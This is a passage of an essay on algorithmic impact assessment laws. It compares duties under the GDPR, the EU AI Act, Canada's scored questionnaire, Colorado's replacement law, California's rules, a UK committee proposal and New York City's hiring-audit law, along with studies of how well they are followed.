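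Harm to groups and weak incentives are therefore enough to justify assessments of readable systems too. Opacity changes who can do the assessing. A charity could use a published table and some census data to estimate which groups would lose points, even if the lender refused to help. If the lender instead uses a network that only it can run, the charity depends on the lender's own tests, which strengthens the case for compelling the lender to carry them out. Secrecy matters more here than unreadable hidden layers, since the charity could test a published network itself if it had suitable files.

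Opacity is also a poor guide to which systems need an assessment. Under a law that covered only opaque models, the Australian government could have launched Robodebt without an assessment, while a streaming service would have had to assess the network that recommends its songs.

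## Impact assessment laws in practice

Under most existing assessment laws, the duty to assess a system depends on what it is used for and how much harm it could do. A bank that replaces its deep network with a table of points usually still has to assess the new system. The laws differ more in who must do the assessment and who may read the result.

| Law | Who must assess | When | Who receives the result |
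|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 35 | Any organisation that decides how to use the personal data | Before processing likely to create a high risk for people | The organisation itself, and the data protection authority if it asks |
| EU AI Act, Article 27 | Public bodies, private firms providing public services, and deployers that score credit or price life and health insurance | Before first use of most Annex III systems, from 2 December 2027 | The market surveillance authority |
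| Canada's Directive on Automated Decision-Making | Federal departments | Before a system that makes or supports decisions about people goes live | The public |
| California's privacy regulations | Businesses covered by the state's privacy law | Before significant automated decisions and other risky uses of personal data | The privacy agency, mostly in summary |

### Two assessments for one European bank

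Article 35 of the GDPR always requires an impact assessment when an organisation systematically and extensively evaluates people by automated means and bases significant decisions on the results. Unlike Article 22, this rule is not limited to decisions based "solely" on automated processing. A bank must therefore assess the network that scores its loan applicants even if loan officers read every file.

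The bank must describe the processing and its purpose, judge whether it is necessary and proportionate, identify the risks to people, and say how it will address them, but it does not have to publish any of this. "Where appropriate", it must also ask the people affected, or their representatives, for their views. If the risk would remain high despite the bank's precautions, it must consult the data protection authority before it starts.

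Article 27 of the AI Act adds a fundamental rights impact assessment, which must cover:

- the process in which the deployer will use the system;
- how long and how often it will use it;
- the kinds of people and groups likely to be affected;
- the specific risks of harm to them, taking account of the developer's instructions;
- how humans will oversee the system;
- what the deployer will do if the risks materialise, including how it will handle complaints.

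The bank must do this because it scores credit. A private employer that ranks job applications with a high-risk system generally does not have to, although its applicants may be entitled to an explanation under Article 86. The employer will usually still need a GDPR assessment, which gives applicants some protection of this type.

Suppose the bank's network refuses 30% of recent immigrants and 10% of comparable applicants. Article 27 requires the bank to consider which groups the network might harm, but does not expressly require it to run the network on those groups' files and report the refusal rates. The bank could write that "people with short credit histories may be at a disadvantage" and describe a complaints procedure. A demanding authority might send that back as too vague. The AI Office, the Commission's department for AI, must supply a template for the assessment, and much will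 depend on whether the template requires test results. The bank may also reuse its GDPR assessment where that already covers the same points.

Article 27 does not apply yet. It is in Chapter III, and most of that chapter's high-risk obligations start on 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. A bank whose neural network is already in use by then can also use the grace period for older systems.

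### Scoring a Canadian benefits tool

Canada has the most mechanical of these assessments. The federal *Directive on Automated Decision-Making*, from the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat, has been in effect since April 2019. It covers any system, tool or statistical model, including simple formulas, used to make an administrative decision or a related assessment about a client.

The current questionnaire has 65 questions about risk, worth up to 169 points, and 41 about precautions, worth up to 77, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool*. If $r$ is the risk score, $m$ the score for precautions and $m_{\max}$ the most a department could get for precautions, then:

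$$\text{current score} = \begin{cases} r & \text{if } m < 0.8\,m_{\max} \\ 0.85\,r & \text{if } m \ge 0.8\,m_{\max} \end{cases}$$

The current score, as a percentage of the maximum risk score, puts the system in one of four levels, and the level determines what the department owes people:

| Level | Percentage | Explanation | Human involvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | 0–25% | A general one, published for common results | None required |
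| II | 26–50% | One sent with each refusal | None required |
| III | 51–75% | One sent with each refusal | A human makes the final decision |
| IV | 76–100% | One sent with each refusal | A human makes the final decision |

One assessment on the public register covers a machine-learning tool for managing the workload of Employment Insurance, Canada's unemployment benefit. Officers recalculate a claim if the claimant asks about her file, and the process prioritizes active claims. The Government of Canada's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment Results* gives the tool 30 points for risk and 29 for precautions.

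An earlier version of the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Algorithmic Impact Assessment tool* had maximum scores of 126 for risk and 46 for precautions. On that scale, the assessed tool got 63% for precautions, too little for the 15% deduction, so its current score stayed at 30, or 24% of the maximum. On today's scale, 30 points would be 18%, again with no deduction, and both percentages fall within Level I.

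At that level, the department does not have to get an expert review or tell people in advance that a machine is involved. It must publish a general explanation of common results, but the directive does not require it to write to a claimant whose file the tool gives the lowest priority. On the older scale, three more points would have put the tool in Level II. The department would then have had to find an outside reviewer and send each person it refused an explanation that included the main factors behind the decision.

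The section on the algorithm, which includes whether the system can explain its outputs, is worth at most 15 of the 169 points. A completely unreadable network can therefore stay in Level I if the other answers in its assessment score low enough. This scoring fits the view that opacity is a poor guide to which systems are dangerous, but it also means that an unreadable network may be subject to only the lightest duty to explain.

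Under the instructions, a department that doesn't know the answer to a question should choose the option with the lowest score. This rule is strict about precautions, since a department gets no credit for a safeguard it can't confirm, but it is lenient about risks. A department that doesn't know how a vendor's model treats protected characteristics can get a lower risk score than one that has checked and found a problem.

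Consultation is worth only 10 of the 77 points for precautions. A department that consulted nobody could still score 67, or 87%, and earn the deduction. If its risk score were 95, or 56% of the maximum, the system would be at Level III and a human would have to make the final decision. The deduction would lower the score to 48%, and the department could let the system decide alone.

A higher level does not guarantee a useful explanation either. By December 2023, Immigration, Refugees and Citizenship Canada (IRCC) had published seven assessments, including one that placed its tool for sorting visitor visa applications in Level II, according to its *CIMM* (2023). In another Level II assessment, IRCC (2023) warns that the system's rules "may not be disclosed to the public", to protect the integrity of the immigration system. A refused applicant could therefore get a letter that meets most of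 the directive's requirements without learning which rule sent her file to the slow queue.

### Colorado drops its assessments

In May 2024 Colorado passed the first broad American state law on high-risk AI. It would have required deployers to use reasonable care to prevent discrimination by their systems, and to assess each system every year and after any substantial change. Each assessment would have covered the system's purpose, data, performance, limitations and risk of discrimination, and the steps taken against that risk. The attorney general could have demanded the assessments, but deployers would not have had to publish them in full.

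No company ever had to complete an impact assessment under Colorado's AI Act. The legislature postponed the Act from February to June 2026, and in May 2026 Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, *Senate Bill 26-189*, that does not require the assessments. The new law applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027 in areas including lending, jobs, housing, insurance and education. It covers technology that "materially influences" a decision, so a company can't avoid the law just by having an employee sign off on an algorithm's score.

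Polis had signed the 2024 Act reluctantly. He worried about its effect on a growing industry, about each state having different rules, and about making companies responsible for discriminatory results regardless of intent. President Trump singled out the Act in an executive order of December 2025, on the grounds that it could force models to produce false results. Another objection was that a small company often can't test a hiring tool it buys, so its yearly assessment might have done little more than repeat the vendor's marketing claims.

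Consumer and labour groups defended the original approach. Their best argument is that letters to individuals do not reveal harm to groups. The new Act leaves existing anti-discrimination laws in place, and it voids contracts that would let a developer or deployer pass on liability for its own discrimination. But a claimant needs evidence to use those laws, and the abandoned assessments might have contained some.

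How much the replacement helps depends on what went wrong. If the applicant whose file includes €5,000 of another woman's debt lived in Denver, the lender would have to warn her that it uses an automated system, which it could do with a prominent public notice. Within 30 days of refusing her, it would have to describe the decision and the system's role in plain language and tell her how to ask what kinds of data it used and where they came from. She could correct the debt record and request a review by a person with the authority to overrule the system. These are the right tools for her problem, which an annual assessment would probably have missed.

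If the network refuses immigrants three times as often as everyone else, each refused immigrant can get a letter and a review, but no one has to compare the refusal rates. The 2024 Act would have required the lender to analyse the risk of such a disparity, but not to tell the immigrants what it found.

The individual rights are also thinner than they look:

- The 2024 Act would have made deployers state the principal reasons for a refusal. The new one requires only a description of the decision and of the part the system played. A landlord could tell a rejected tenant that a screening score counted heavily against her without saying why it was low. Lenders still have to give reasons under federal law.
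- The human reviewer must have access to the principal factors behind the output, but the Act does not say that the applicant must see them.
- She can correct facts about herself, but not "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations".
- The company has to offer a human review only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Under the Act, the attorney general must issue rules by 1 January on how to describe the system's role and data, which could improve the letters. Enforcement looks weaker. Only the attorney general can enforce the new duties, and until 2030 companies will usually get 60 days to fix a violation first. The legislature set aside $46,190 and assumed the job would take 0.4 of an extra full-time employee.

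The Act requires developers to keep version numbers and change logs for at least three years, and deployers to keep the records needed to show that they complied. This modest provision gives an applicant who asks in November about a refusal in March a better chance of learning which version of the model scored her, which impact assessments would not have done. But the Act does not require anyone to keep that version in working order, so the lender may know which version it used and still be unable to run it.

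### California keeps them

California's rules for individual automated decisions also become binding on companies on 1 January 2027. Companies must notify people before using such a system, and people have a right to opt out in some cases and to learn how the system processed their data to produce its output about them. Unlike Colorado, California also requires a risk assessment.

A business that uses automated technology for a significant decision, such as hiring someone or renting them a home, must weigh the benefits against the possible harm to people's privacy and describe its safeguards. This assessment must cover the system's logic, including its assumptions and limitations. The stated goal of the assessment is to restrict or stop the processing if the risks outweigh the benefits. For uses that began before 2026 and continue, the business has until 31 December 2027 to finish the first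 assessment. It must report to the state's privacy agency by April 2028 and hand over the full document if the agency or the attorney general asks.

California's rules cover only technology that replaces or substantially replaces human decision-making, whereas Colorado's Act can apply when a score influences the result. An employer whose recruiter actually weighs a ranking along with other evidence may therefore fall outside California's rules but not Colorado's. California's privacy law also exempts personal data covered by federal financial privacy law, which excludes much of consumer lending.

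### A British committee wants prior approval

The United Kingdom's Parliament has received a more demanding proposal in the Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI*, published on 14 September 2026. The committee's MPs and peers name opacity as one of the features that make AI harmful. They add that people often don't know a system is affecting them, and that large developers are too free to pass liability on to the organisations that use their products.

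In *Wide-ranging AI Bill needed to address severe human rights risks* (2026), the Joint Committee on Human Rights calls for an AI Bill with heavier duties for riskier systems. Everyone in the supply chain would have to carry out due diligence to prevent unacceptable risks to human rights, in proportion to their role and the seriousness of the risk. High-risk systems would need approval before anyone could provide or deploy them. A single regulator would oversee these rules and could punish violations. The law would also ban some uses.

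Prior approval would stop organisations from deciding whether their own assessments are good enough, but it would cause delays and require officials who can tell a good test from a bad one. The committee would like Parliament to set broad principles and leave the details to codes of practice, which are easier to update.

The proposal does less for explanations of individual decisions. Deployers of AI would have to give "a full and comprehensible explanation of what it is being used for", as quoted in *UK government faces 2-month deadline to answer MPs and peers* (Rijo, 2026). That would tell a claimant that a benefits office uses AI to look for fraud, but not why she was picked. The committee separately wants stronger data protection safeguards for automated decisions, and says that having a human in the loop does not by itself make human involvement meaningful.

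The government's reply was due on 14 November. It had not appeared by 1 December, when campaign groups complained to the prime minister in the Open Rights Group's *Joint letter for rights-based AI Regulation* (2026).

### What compliance studies have measured

New York City's Local Law 144, in force since July 2023, is related to impact assessment laws. It requires employers to get a bias audit of an automated hiring tool within a year of using it, publish information about the audit and notify candidates (*From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, 2024). An independent auditor calculates an impact ratio for each race and gender category by dividing its selection rate by the highest selection rate of any category. If a tool recommends 40% of men and 30% of women, the ratio for women is 0.75. The law does not set a minimum ratio, so an employer can publish a very low one and keep using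 the tool.

In *Null Compliance* (2024), Wright, Muenster and colleagues had 155 student investigators check 391 employers, searching as job seekers would. The students found audit reports from 18 employers and notices to candidates from 13. *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) cites another count, which found only 19 published audits in the law's first six months.

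The study can't show that about 95% of employers broke the law, because the duty applies only to tools that substantially assist or replace human discretion, and employers judge for themselves whether theirs do. A missing audit might mean that an employer has no such tool, has one but thinks it falls outside the law, or is ignoring the law. Outsiders can't tell which, and Wright and colleagues named the paper after this problem. An employer with a bad result also has a reason to decide that the law never covered it, so the published ratios may look better than the typical one.

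Canada avoids part of this problem because departments must publish their assessments, but publication has not made visa decisions understandable to applicants. *Is This Not Enough?* (Das, Ahmed and colleagues, 2026) compares the immigration department's assessment of its visa-sorting tool, and an expert review of it, with discussions among applicants on Reddit. The official documents emphasise transparency, safeguards and limited effects, but applicants were trying to work out the criteria from one another's refusals. They also described long, uncertain waits as a harm in themselves, and Das and colleagues think the assessment does not adequately capture this harm.

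People who post on Reddit are not a random sample of applicants, and they usually can't know what the sorting tool did with their files. Some of their confusion may come from human officers or slow paperwork. The study is good evidence that the published assessment left applicants' questions unanswered, but it does not show whether the assessment made the tool fairer.

*Assessing AI Impact Assessments* (2023) describes the closest thing to an experiment, a classroom study in which 38 university students played roles such as product manager and filled in one of three real questionnaires, including Canada's, for an imaginary generative AI system. The exercise seemed to change how they saw the system's risks and AI experts' responsibility for dealing with them, but the students doubted that the forms were a good way to foresee harm. Company staff, who have products to sell and deadlines to meet,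 might react quite differently.

European assessments under the GDPR are harder to study because organisations can keep them private, but court cases reveal a little about them. In 2020 the Court of Appeal in London found that South Wales Police had not properly assessed their use of live facial recognition, as required by a rule for police forces that closely resembles Article 35. Their assessment had not dealt with the risks of leaving officers so much discretion over whom to look for and where. The judges also found that the police had breached their equality duty, because they had never made sure that the software was free of racial or sex bias. The assessment had existed for years without leading anyone to run this obvious test. But it did give the claimant a document to challenge, which Loomis did not have.

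None of these studies measures whether an assessment prevented a wrongful refusal or narrowed a gap between groups. Such evidence cannot exist yet for Article 27 of the AI Act and never will for Colorado's assessments. California's first deadline for existing systems is a year away.

Canada could produce some evidence sooner. A system that scores 50% can refuse people without human involvement, but one that scores 51% needs a human to make the final decision. If departments recorded how often people successfully challenged decisions made just above and below this cutoff, researchers could compare the rates. However, there may be too few systems near the cutoff for a reliable comparison, and some departments may have chosen their answers to stay below it.
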